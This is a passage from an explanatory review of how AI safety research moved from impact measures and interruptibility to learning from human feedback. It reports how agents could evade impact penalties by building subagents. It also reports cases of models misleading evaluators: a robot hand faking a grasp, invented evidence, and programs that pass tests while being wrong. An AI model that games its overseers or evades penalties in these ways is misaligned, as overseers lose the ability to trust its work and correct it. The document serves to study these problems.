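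A 2025 study by Engels and colleagues at MIT was less encouraging. It estimated how well oversight would work through a chain of models, each supervising a somewhat stronger one. The study considered a gap of 400 Elo points between the first overseer and the final system, which in chess would give the stronger player about 91% of the points. The estimated success rate was 52% in a debate game, but only 10% when the task was to find a backdoor hidden in code. Both figures come from simplified games between language models.

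## How large was the shift, and when did it happen?

Nobody seems to have published a yearly count of papers on side effects, interruptibility or reward tampering, so any estimate of the shift's size has to rely on broader counts of safety research. By 2022–2024, human feedback was the largest topic in the leading companies' published safety work. The older topics had a much smaller share of the field than before, but researchers didn't necessarily write many fewer papers on them. There had never been many, and the rest of the field grew very quickly.

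### What the companies published

The most useful count of company research is *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024). They found 80 safety papers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to the single category that fitted it best.

| Category | Papers |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback (RLHF, AI feedback, debate, amplification) | 31 |
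| Mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a network) | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Four other categories with papers or none: safety by design, unlearning, deliberately misaligned test models, multi-agent safety | 5 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 |

Delaney and colleagues' list has no category for side effects or interruptibility, although the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues was one of its seven main sources. Reward tampering appears only as an example under power-seeking. Delaney and colleagues kept two categories that contained no company papers, so they didn't leave topics out just because the companies had neglected them. Side effects had apparently stopped counting as a separate line of research.

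The count starts in 2022, so it doesn't cover the companies' earlier work. It also leaves out unpublished work and blog posts. As a rough comparison, DeepMind researchers contributed to at least seven papers on side effects, interruption or reward tampering between 2016 and 2020, all described in earlier sections.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared research from five companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. It counted 383 safety and reliability papers with a company author and 795 with a university author. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. But the university papers came mainly from searching a general database for titles and abstracts with terms such as "language model", "transformer" or "generative model". That search would miss most research on agents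 in gridworlds, so the comparison can't show whether universities stopped doing such research.

Citation counts also favour the feedback work. Strauss and colleagues report about 13,000 citations for the InstructGPT paper. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) selects four canonical papers with over 1,000 citations each: the 2017 human-preferences paper, the InstructGPT paper and two Anthropic papers on training assistants. The selection relied partly on judgement and was aimed at papers about values, so it is better evidence of reputation than of how much research people did.

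"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was also widely cited, but perhaps not mainly by people developing solutions to the problems it described. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used a map that groups papers by citation links and found the 2016 paper in a cluster of 1,268 papers on AI risk and the future of AI. Only a popular book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil had more citations in that cluster. The clusters on learning rewards from people were elsewhere on the map.

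### A smaller share of a much larger field

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) covers every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. A language model classified the papers by title and abstract.

| Year | Safety papers | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
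| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (two conferences) | 999 | 8.3% |

A topic's share of safety research can shrink even if the number of papers on it stays the same. Five papers a year on side effects at these conferences would have made up 19% of safety research in 2020, 5% in 2023 and 0.5% in 2026.

Agent foundations is the mostly theoretical study of idealised agents, and people often apply the label to work like Soares and colleagues' on shutdown. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that the topic fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The number of agent foundations papers rose slightly, from about six to about eight, but their share fell because the total number of safety papers grew from roughly 35 to about 1,300.

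The shift involved few people. The three conferences accepted only 215 safety papers between 2019 and 2023, so a small number of researchers could change the composition of the field by switching topics. Most of the growth in safety papers came after 2023, when the leading companies had already settled on learning from human feedback.

Much of the field still worked on topics other than feedback. Across all years, the three-conference count has 457 papers on alignment training and 164 on scalable oversight, together 27% of the total. Interpretability is the largest category, with 657. Neither this count nor the company count has a category for side effects or interruptibility.

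The evidence for a fall in absolute output is weak. Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020) recorded 73 technical papers from safety organisations in 2019 and 50 in 2020. The fall was smaller, from 92 to 82, when they included other organisations, and it became a rise when they added blog posts. They couldn't explain the drop but suggested the pandemic and delays in finding recent papers as possible causes. They didn't sort papers by topic, so even if the fall was real, their counts don't show which kind of research declined.

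Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, collected papers and forum posts from the field. According to *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI*, which presents the same project, an apparent fall in the number of preprints in recent years was spurious. The project used software to sort the literature into five clusters. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) describes one cluster as covering agents trained to act, including both safe reinforcement learning and reward learning, and another as covering scalable oversight and non-agent systems, including language models. This grouping doesn't match the division between problem-specific and feedback-based agendas. It suggests that researchers changed which systems they studied as well as which methods they used.

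### Universities and the trouble with definitions

Estimates of the amount of safety research depend heavily on the definition. *The state of global AI safety research*, from ETO, a data project at Georgetown University, estimates that there were about 30,000 articles between 2017 and 2022, with growth of 315% over the period. Its definition includes subjects such as data poisoning and algorithmic fairness. The three-conference count uses a narrower definition and includes only 114 papers from 2019 to 2022.

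The definition of safety research matters most when counting university work. Silva classified work on conservative reinforcement learning, which trains agents to act cautiously, as general machine learning. Of 1,882 papers that an earlier survey had called safety research, Silva classified 27% as safety, 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning. A university group could therefore have worked on safe agents throughout the period without appearing in Silva's safety figures.

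Academic work on these subjects continued. Turner's doctoral research at Oregon State University, which produced attainable utility preservation, ran until 2022, and the robot-planning study that applied a related idea appeared in 2023. Researchers also kept working on constrained reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximises its reward while keeping a separately measured quantity, such as the number of collisions, below a limit. OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of test environments for this work, in 2019, and a group at Peking University released a successor in 2023. This approach requires the designer to specify what to limit, a requirement that impact measures were meant to avoid.

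Learning from people was also an established academic subject long before language models. Toner and Acharya's eight safety-related clusters contained 15,197 papers, 4,039 of them in clusters on reward learning. Most of the reward-learning papers were about robots, and the most cited was a 2009 survey of how robots learn from demonstrations. Toner and Acharya doubted that safety motivated much of this work. Their search terms included "corrigibility" and "safe exploration" but not side effects or interruptibility, so they could have missed a small cluster on either.

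The shift therefore describes the leading companies, and the researchers who moved between them, better than it describes universities.

### From proposals to company strategy

The feedback agenda went from a set of proposals to a company's stated strategy in about four years. In 2018, OpenAI researchers proposed debate and iterated amplification, and Leike and colleagues at DeepMind set out their plan for reward modelling. DeepMind also kept working on the older topics, publishing the future-tasks method, REALab and decoupled approval in 2020.

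OpenAI's 2018 proposals were mostly about answering questions, so language models were a natural place to test them. The first results from training these models on human preferences came in 2019. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, dates the method's move to language models to 2019–2022, with much of this work starting between the releases of GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020.

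*What just happened?* (2026), a retrospective by former researcher Richard Ngo, describes how safety research and model-building came together at OpenAI. Amodei pushed to scale up GPT-2 and then GPT-3, partly on the grounds that stronger models would help alignment research. Ngo quotes Irving as recalling that the team struggled to get language models to follow instructions and then decided to make the models stronger. Ngo is very critical of these decisions and relies partly on his own memories, but the order of events fits the publication record.

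Several of the main researchers changed jobs in 2021. Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which published its first paper on training a language assistant that December. Leike left DeepMind for OpenAI, and Christiano left OpenAI to found the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. By the end of the year, people who had worked on the 2017 human-preferences paper led safety work on language models at two of the three leading companies.

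The InstructGPT paper and Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant followed in early 2022. In August, OpenAI published *Our approach to alignment research*, which described the company's whole technical plan in terms of feedback and ways to extend it. None of the plan's three aims was a remedy for a particular failure such as side effects. August 2022 is therefore probably the best date for the end of the shift at OpenAI.

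### The Superalignment team

OpenAI made its largest public commitment to this plan in July 2023, when it announced a Superalignment team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The team had four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It would first build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then scale up its work with large amounts of computing power. Training such a system would require scalable oversight. OpenAI also planned to study how models generalise from tasks that people can supervise to tasks they can't, to automate the search for bad behaviour, and to deliberately train misaligned models to check that its tests could detect them.

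OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, to be used over the four years. The pledge did not cover computing power secured later, so if OpenAI's supply grew fivefold, the pledged amount would be only 4% of the new total.

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. It produced the weak-to-strong experiments by Burns and colleagues, but in May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received the promised 20% of computing power. The pledge is therefore poor evidence of what OpenAI spent on this research, though it is good evidence that OpenAI wanted to be known for it.

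The team's leaders did not return to the older problems after it ended. Leike joined Anthropic later in May to continue working on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and automated alignment research. Schulman took over OpenAI's alignment work, then joined Anthropic in August.

### Careers

Leike's career follows the shift closely. He went from the gridworlds paper to the reward-modelling agenda in about a year, and from 2021 he worked on that agenda at companies building large language models. Schulman's route was less direct, since he co-wrote the 2016 paper but worked mainly on reinforcement learning, including PPO. By 2021 he was working on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet to answer questions. Ngo remembers Schulman arguing that WebGPT was alignment research because a model that could look things up would be more honest. Ngo also describes WebGPT as the direct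 predecessor of ChatGPT.

These careers are a small and selective sample. Other researchers stayed closer to the original problems. Krakovna, for example, remained at DeepMind, where her later work included a 2023 paper on whether training lets power-seeking tendencies persist. She and Turner both stopped developing impact measures, and both have explained why.

### What continued under other names

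Some of the older research is hard to count because its labels changed. According to *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023), the field had no common knowledge of "what is abandoned and why, what is renamed". For example, a search for "side effects" would miss a current study of agents that delete files without permission, and one for "interruptibility" would miss a test of whether a language model sabotages its own shutdown.

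The methods have successors too. Researchers working on AI control look for precautions that work even if a model tries to get around them, much as the sandboxes and trip wires of 2016 were meant to. In 2023, researchers at Peking University applied constrained reinforcement learning to language models. Their method, Safe RLHF, trains one model to predict helpfulness and another to predict harm, then maximises predicted helpfulness while limiting predicted harm. In 2025, a Google DeepMind team that included Lindner, who had reviewed the problems of impact measures in 2021, published MONA. Like decoupled approval, it has the agent optimise one step at a time and leaves an overseer to judge the long-term consequences.

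## Why did the authors of impact measures stop working on them?

Turner and Krakovna, who did the most to develop impact measures, had both moved on to other problems by the end of 2022. They had come to doubt that impact measures would help much with aligning very capable AI. Many of these doubts had already come up in a discussion Turner started in April 2019. Neither blamed a failed experiment, and their last large test, Turner's in SafeLife, had gone fairly well.

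### The objections of 2019

Oliver Habryka had recommended a grant for Turner, but wrote that he thought research on impact measures was very unlikely to produce much progress on the core problems of alignment. Turner responded by asking on an online forum why people were so pessimistic. He noted that a pessimist might believe that nobody could build a good impact measure, or that even a perfect one would be of little use.

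Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, doubted that anyone could build a good impact measure. He had argued the month before that an impact measure needed to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe, and let the AI system do useful work. He thought that it was hard to meet all three requirements and that designers had mostly neglected usefulness. For example, an impact measure that ignores human values and is strict enough to stop an AI system from causing an epidemic would probably also stop it from curing cancer.

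Turner's SafeLife experiments the following year partly addressed this, because attainable utility preservation (AUP) usually didn't reduce the agent's reward. But the tasks were small, and nothing an agent could do in SafeLife was a catastrophe in Shah's sense.

Krakovna listed her own concerns. She worried most that the real world is full of details nobody cares about, such as the positions of air molecules, and that these details may dominate an impact measure that ignores human values.

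A small calculation shows how this could happen with AUP's random goals. The room from the relative-reachability example has four possible states and a vase that the agent can break. If each state has a random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent can go to the best state it can reach, the best of $n$ rewards averages $n/(n+1)$. The agent can reach all four states while the vase is intact, for an average of 0.8, but only two after breaking it, for an average of 0.67.

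If the agent can also put the air into any of 1,000 arrangements, each counted as a different state, it can reach 4,000 states with the vase intact and 2,000 after breaking it. Its expected scores on a random goal are then 0.99975 and 0.9995. Breaking the vase barely lowers the score because some arrangement of the air satisfies nearly any random goal. The designer could give the penalty more weight, but this would also penalize harmless actions more.

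Krakovna suggested that an agent unable to perceive air molecules would ignore them, as people do. But some things that are hard to perceive, such as poisonous gas in a room, matter a great deal. She suspected that no impact measure could be both useful and completely independent of human values.

Krakovna also worried about butterfly effects. Taking a different route to work might change which people are born later, so strictly speaking no action has a low impact. People deal with this by holding one another responsible only for effects that are easy to predict. If an impact penalty worked the same way, an agent might deliberately cause harm through chains of events too complicated for the penalty to cover. The easiest solution she could see was to limit the agent's ability to predict the effects of its actions, which would also make it less useful.

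Turner replied that AUP measured the agent's abilities, not changes in the world, and that a large gain in power should affect almost any goal, however arbitrary. He asked whether the air molecules would still cause trouble if the only auxiliary goal was for the agent to stay switched on. Krakovna agreed that they would not.

This defence made AUP less useful for its original purpose. Penalizing changes in an agent's ability to stay switched on might discourage it from taking over a power station, but gives it no reason to go around a vase. Another participant, Wei Dai, similarly thought AUP aimed to prevent catastrophes and not side effects in general, so an AI system that relied on it for safety would still be unsafe for ordinary work such as inventing a better widget.

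Daniel Filan, an alignment researcher who later interviewed both Turner and Krakovna, thought impact measures might be redundant. Any computer that does something important will slightly change the weather, the traffic, and who meets whom. To disregard such changes, an impact measure would have to represent the world much as people do when they decide what matters. Filan suspected that developing such a measure would take about as much human input as teaching a computer human values, in which case designers could teach the values instead. He described this as more of an impression than a belief.

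Krakovna argued that an impact measure could depend on human values as long as it was easier to design than a full account of them, which may answer Filan. One existing method inferred what people cared about from how they had already arranged the agent's environment. Filan's objection depends on whether an impact measure is easier to design, but the discussion produced no evidence about this.

Other objections would apply even to a perfect measure. Christiano expected AI to make the world change faster and become more complicated until, over months or years, people could no longer steer it. Limiting the impact of any single system might not prevent this, and people would want AI systems with large effects to help them cope. Turner himself pointed out that impact measures are an extra burden, which competing developers would be tempted to avoid. If people could build powerful AI but not align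 it, a single developer who set the penalty too low could cause a disaster.

### Agents that build other agents

Armstrong, who had proposed utility indifference, also designed impact measures, but he said they worked only in narrow circumstances. In early 2020 he published a more technical objection, that an agent could escape its penalty by building another agent.

His simplest example, in *Appendix*, is a robot in a long corridor. It gets a reward when any robot stands on a blue button at the far end. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, and a robot that reaches one can jump anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful. To discourage this, the designer penalises changes in the robot's ability to reach a red button that is accessible only by teleporting.

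Suppose reaching the red button is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. That goal is worth about 0.73 when the robot is two moves from a teleporter and 0.81 when it is one move away, so moving closer incurs a penalty. If the penalty is large enough, the robot zigzags down the corridor to always stay two moves from the nearest teleporter.

The robot can do better by building a second robot. During the building, the first robot stays two moves from a teleporter, so its own ability to reach the red button doesn't change and it gets no penalty. It then does nothing for the rest of the episode, which also adds no penalty because the stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing. The second robot goes to a teleporter and jumps to the blue button, which earns the first robot its reward, and the penalty never includes the second robot's power.

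Armstrong tested fixes in a longer piece, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). One was to compare predicted futures as well as the next state. If these predictions assume that the first robot will follow a particular plan, it can program the second robot to preserve the first's measured abilities only while the first follows that plan. The first robot then departs from the plan, and the second can do anything. This trick fails if the predicted plan is to do nothing, because the first robot really is doing nothing and so never departs from the plan. The second robot then remains under some restrictions, as it does with a baseline of inaction from the start. But these only prevent it from doing certain things, while the original penalty was meant to stop the agent from gaining the power to do them.

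The underlying problem is that these penalties depend on what an agent could do in the future, so the agent can reduce them by restricting itself, even without a second robot. For example, a robot that makes itself unable to turn while walking could pass right beside a button without gaining any measured ability to press it.

Armstrong thought this problem was worse for AUP than for relative reachability. AUP is meant to keep the agent from becoming powerful, and building a second robot defeats that aim. Relative reachability is meant to keep options open, and an agent that builds a second robot still has to do that. His examples were thought experiments that he had solved by hand, and they require an agent that can design and program another agent. They showed that the formulas had a loophole, but not that a trained agent would find it.

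In a reply to Armstrong, Turner called the objection "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement". He soon proposed replacing the random auxiliary goals with the agent's own task, so that the agent would incur a penalty for becoming better able to do that task. An agent that built a machine to hold down its measured ability at the task would then also hold down its real ability.

This proposal caused new disagreements:

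- Armstrong pointed out that doing nothing still reduced the penalty to zero. An agent could also time the construction of a second agent so that continuing to build looked no better than pausing.
- Shah asked what it would mean for an agent to work on curing cancer without becoming better able to cure cancer.
- Krakovna objected that the new version couldn't prevent ordinary side effects even in principle. Her example was an AI system that designs viruses in a laboratory. It would incur a penalty for reading biology textbooks, which improve its ability to design viruses, but not for letting a virus escape and cause a pandemic.

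Turner agreed that the new version was wrong for worlds like SafeLife, but he was thinking of superintelligent systems. He expected these to avoid breaking vases as long as people had power over them, so he considered power-seeking the more important problem. Krakovna, the other main designer of impact measures, disagreed with him about their purpose and regarded avoiding side effects as essential to any good one.

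### How Turner changed his mind

By 2020, Turner had doubts about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI. He repeated the arguments about competition and gradual loss of control, and said he valued the research mainly for clearing up confusion, because precise definitions of "impact" and "power" would help people discuss AI risk without misunderstanding one another. He also said he might change direction after finishing his PhD in about two years.

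He was more optimistic about less capable systems. That year he gave a 65% chance that some version of AUP would solve side effects for agents less capable than people, across an extremely wide range of real-world tasks. He gave only a 25% chance that there was a simple formula for designing an objective that avoids catastrophe.

His research was also taking him to another subject. When he published AUP in 2019, he couldn't explain formally why preserving an agent's ability to pursue random goals should preserve its ability to pursue the right one. While trying to explain this, he proved a series of theorems about when an agent's best policy is to gain power, which became the other main part of his doctoral work.

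On Filan's podcast AXRP (2021), Turner described two hopes for impact measures. The practical hope was for a robot that does its job without breaking things. The ambitious one was for a very capable AI system that does something useful without changing the world too much, despite an imperfect objective. He had become less excited about the ambitious hope, partly because he expected competing companies to keep allowing their systems a little more impact. He also said that impact measures don't address inner alignment, the problem of making a trained system pursue the goal its designers trained it on. He had also begun to think that giving an AI system an objective to maximise was the wrong way to make it behave well.

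In 2022 Turner developed this last point into an argument, mainly about policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO, that reward is not the optimization target. If a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever processes in its network led it to recognise the rubbish and pick it up. The robot does not necessarily learn to seek reward. If it later learned that pressing its own reward button would change its habits, it might avoid the button so that it would keep tidying.

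Some theorems show that a reinforcement learner will converge on the policy with the highest reward under certain conditions, which include trying every action. Turner argued that these conditions don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. He advised researchers to stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximise and to study how training shapes an agent's reasoning.

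This undermines part of the case for impact measures. An impact measure corrects an objective on the assumption that the agent will maximise the corrected version. If trained agents aren't maximisers, proofs about the best policy are less relevant to them. Armstrong's objection also becomes less worrying, because it assumes an agent that searches for any way to reduce its penalty. But a penalty can still change what an agent learns. Turner had trained his SafeLife agents with PPO, and the penalty reduced their side effects whether or not they were seeking reward.

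Turner later withdrew part of the argument. He had assumed that an agent would learn to do tasks long before it knew what reward was, but a language model has been trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning could therefore strengthen any tendency it has to seek reward. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, but still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously. He distinguishes reward-seeking from the more familiar case of a coding model that writes the expected test answers into its program. That is an unintended solution to the task, and it doesn't show that the model values reward for its own sake.

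Alex Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, still presented attainable utility preservation (AUP) in June 2022 as a way to limit an agent's impact. In a retrospective on his PhD that year, he called AUP "pointless" for aligning artificial general intelligence, though he was still proud of the SafeLife result. He wrote that he should have stopped working on impact measures and power-seeking much earlier. He had continued partly because he found it comfortable to prove theorems about well-defined problems and partly because he worried about criticism.

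Turner wrote that he had become more pessimistic about impact measures, but also about iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, two of the main proposals for extending human feedback. A preference for learning from human feedback therefore does not explain why he left impact measures. He had no specific new objection to any of these methods, but he and Quintin Pope, another researcher, were now developing a theory of how training gives AI systems many different values that become active in different situations. Turner suspected that having a new reason for hope had allowed him to admit how little hope he had in the older approaches. At the end of 2022 he turned to experiments on the inner workings of neural networks, and by November 2023 he was working on Google DeepMind's scalable alignment team.

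He gave a different reason in October 2024. Between 2018 and 2021, he had imagined that AI would take a longer route, through robotics and agents trained by reinforcement learning in simulated games. Instead, AI systems learned language and many human concepts along with it. The old examples now seemed "quaint" to him. He found it hard to imagine that a robot based on a language model would understand that its owner wanted a clean room, but break the vases because nobody had mentioned them. It might still break them if it misjudged the effects of its actions.

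Turner still thought AUP might be useful for training language-model agents to check with a person before doing anything with a large impact, though he added that just asking them to check might be enough.

### Krakovna's shorter explanation

Krakovna was still discussing her two main papers on side effects in May 2021, on AXRP (2021). In a comment on Turner's 2022 retrospective, she agreed that impact measures were not very useful for alignment, apart from clearing up confusion, and said she had "also moved on from working on this topic". She disagreed with Turner about his research on power-seeking, which she thought could help researchers design safer systems and convince others in machine learning that alignment is hard.

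She didn't say in the comment what had changed her mind. Plausible reasons include her objections from 2019, her disagreement with Turner in 2020, and the mixed results of her own future-tasks method.

### Which reasons rested on evidence?

The table groups the reasons under three claims: impact measures fail, they would not help much even if they worked, and AI developed in a different direction.

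| Reason | Kind | Evidence when people gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties are dominated by irrelevant details or prevent useful work (2019) | The method fails | Mostly thought experiments; SafeLife later gave some evidence against the concern about useful work |
| Agents can evade penalties by building other agents (2020) | The method fails | Examples solved by hand, with no trained agent |
| Competing developers would weaken the penalty (2019–2021) | Success would not help much | A prediction about companies |
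| People may lose control gradually, without one high-impact action (2019) | Success would not help much | A forecast |
| Trained agents may not maximise their objective (2021–2022) | The method fails, at least as a guarantee | Knowledge of how the training algorithms work |
| Language models understand what people want (2024) | AI took another path | The behaviour of real language models |

Only the last reason relies mainly on how AI systems in wide use behave, and Turner gave it two years after he stopped. Instruction-following language models existed by early 2022, so he could have used them as evidence then. But his main example in 2022 was still a robot with a reward button, and he has since written that he did not yet deeply understand language models. The success of language models probably wasn't why he left impact measures, though it may be why he didn't return to them.

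The objections that did influence Turner were mostly about very capable AI. They give much less reason to abandon the practical goal of building a robot that does its job without breaking things. In 2020, Turner still thought this goal was more likely than not to be achieved.

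## Does learned human feedback make separate safety fixes unnecessary?

Turner and Krakovna stopped working on impact measures because they came to doubt them. Researchers who worked on human feedback had another reason not to pursue them. They argued that a system that learns what people want will also learn that people want intact vases and working off-switches, so these problems don't need separate fixes. This argument holds up fairly well for failures that people can see and that happen often enough to appear in the training data, but it is much weaker for failures that are hidden or rare, or that affect the feedback itself. Its proponents acknowledged most of these weaknesses.

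### The argument and its premises

Leike and colleagues made this argument most clearly in 2018. Their list of specification problems included resisting shutdown, causing side effects, cheating when unsupervised, escaping containment and creating other agents that might be unsafe. They pointed out that people understand intuitively why such behaviour is unwanted, and that machine learning had done well at learning fuzzy concepts from examples, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. They reasoned that, with the right data, a reward model should learn to penalise everything on the list, and so intended reward modelling as a "one-stop solution for this entire class of safety problems".

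*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), Anthropic's first paper on training an assistant, made a related argument about research priorities. It argued that most alignment research covered very specialised systems, tested one technique on a sub-problem, or was speculative. This had been excusable when there was no general-purpose AI to study, but large language models had changed that. Askell and her colleagues therefore chose one broad aim, an assistant that is helpful, honest and harmless. People could test it in any way they liked and might find failures that nobody had thought to list. Repeated failures to align it would show which problems were hardest.

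Christiano wrote in January 2023 that much of the earlier work on alignment addressed subsets of the problems that RLHF solves, and that a lot of it was necessary only if RLHF needed far too much data. But he did not think RLHF was enough, and he defended his own work on it from 2017 to 2020 as a first step. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in what might go wrong with it later. A working version would change that, provide components that debate and recursive reward modelling need, and let researchers study failures that they had only argued about.

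Put together, these views amount to an argument with five premises:

1. Some reward function would penalise all of the unwanted behaviour.
2. People can recognise the unwanted behaviour when they judge it.
3. What a system learns from their judgements carries over to situations that nobody has judged.
4. The system cannot gain by influencing the people or equipment that supply the judgements.
5. People can afford to give enough judgements, even about failures that are rare and severe.

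If all five are true, an impact penalty or a special off-switch mechanism adds nothing.

Leike and colleagues proved the first premise in a few lines. Let $H$ be the set of all histories, meaning complete records of what an agent observed and did, in which none of the failures occurs. If $H$ isn't empty, a reward function could give the agent a reward every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to $H$. The best policy for that function avoids every failure. This shows only that a good function exists, so it doesn't favour learning the function over writing it by hand. Leike and colleagues acknowledged that a reward model also has to be able to represent the function, learn it from a reasonable amount of data and apply it correctly to new cases.

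Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected the evidence on whether it can. The 32 researchers included Krueger, who had co-written the 2018 agenda, and Lindner, who had reviewed impact measures. They called a problem tractable if better practice could fix it within RLHF, and fundamental if a full solution would need some other method. Some of their problems bear directly on the argument's remaining premises:

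| Premise | Tractable problems | Fundamental problems |
|---|---|---|
| People recognise the failure | Evaluators are careless, or see only part of the scene | Evaluators cannot judge difficult tasks well |
| Learning carries over | Training changes the situations the reward model has to judge | Reward models misgeneralise, and so do policies trained on correct rewards |
| Nothing influences the feedback | A malicious evaluator corrupts the data | Systems can mislead evaluators |
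| Feedback is affordable | The data do not match real use | Better feedback costs more, and budgets are finite |

Casper and colleagues described their division of RLHF's problems into tractable and fundamental ones as soft, and it rests on their judgement. They also noted that many of these problems affect machine learning in general. So a fundamental flaw in RLHF is not by itself a reason to prefer an impact measure, which may have the same flaw.

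### Can people see the side effect?

A person comparing two video clips can easily penalise a robot for breaking a vase if the vase is in the picture. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The evaluators watched a flat image, so the hand learned to appear to grasp the object by moving between it and the camera. A second camera might have solved this, but more time or information doesn't always help. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries even with no time limit.

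Missed side effects are especially harmful when people give feedback as comparisons, because a comparison doesn't record how much better one option is. Suppose a shortcut always saves a few seconds but causes serious damage, and evaluators notice the damage in only 40% of comparisons. They choose the detour in those cases and the shortcut in the other 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model learns to score the shortcut higher by

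$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

The severity of the damage doesn't enter the calculation. More comparisons of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.41 more precise.

Christiano conceded this weakness, writing that RLHF can produce models that avoid doing things that look bad, but that some bad things look fine. He didn't accept the argument that RLHF does harm by hiding problems. Researchers can still train models without it, or train them with a weak overseer and have a stronger one check the results. *RLHS* (2025) tries to reduce the weakness by simulating what would happen after a model's answer, so that evaluators can judge the answer with hindsight.

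The best-known experiment on this question is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They then paid 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. Training hardly improved correctness, but people approved more of the output:

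| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the first model invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers. The second wrote less readable programs that passed the evaluators' tests but were wrong.

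In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in the earlier paper's code. The reward models for the story task received the question, the possible answers and the argument, but not the story. The code also cut the stories, usually about 5,000 tokens long, to a small fraction of that length, so in 86–88% of cases the model being trained did not have enough information to answer. When they re-ran the original experiment, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

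Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with general preferences, using a newer model and giving both it and the reward model the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they used the newer model but left out the same information as before, accuracy stayed close to chance, although the reward model's score no longer rose while accuracy fell. They did not repeat the human study or re-run the other two experiments. The programming result may be more reliable. Although the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, they said they would be somewhat surprised if flaws like this explained most of the effect.

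Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They said that cutting long inputs is common in practice, and that they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. Even on this reading, the story results are poor evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, because a judge without the story lacks the information to tell right answers from wrong ones, and a model can then improve its score only by being persuasive. The re-run suggests that a model can learn to be right instead when both the model and the judge have the relevant information.

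### Does a learned preference carry over to new situations?

A reward model can also fail when people's judgements are perfect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by replacing people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores were correct by definition. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against one of these smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

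They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-$n$ sampling, generates $n$ answers and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, the gold scores closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

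where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model. Take best-of-$n$ sampling with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ as an illustration. The gold score rises to 1.25 at $d = 2.5$, which takes about 1,400 samples per answer, and is back to 0 at $d = 5$. Meanwhile, the small reward model's own score keeps rising, so a developer who looks only at that score sees steady improvement.

The decline shows that the reward model's errors were not all simple random noise. Suppose the model's score is the true score plus an independent random error, and the true score and the error are normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing high-scoring answers would then produce, on average, half the improvement the scores suggest, but it would not make the answers worse.

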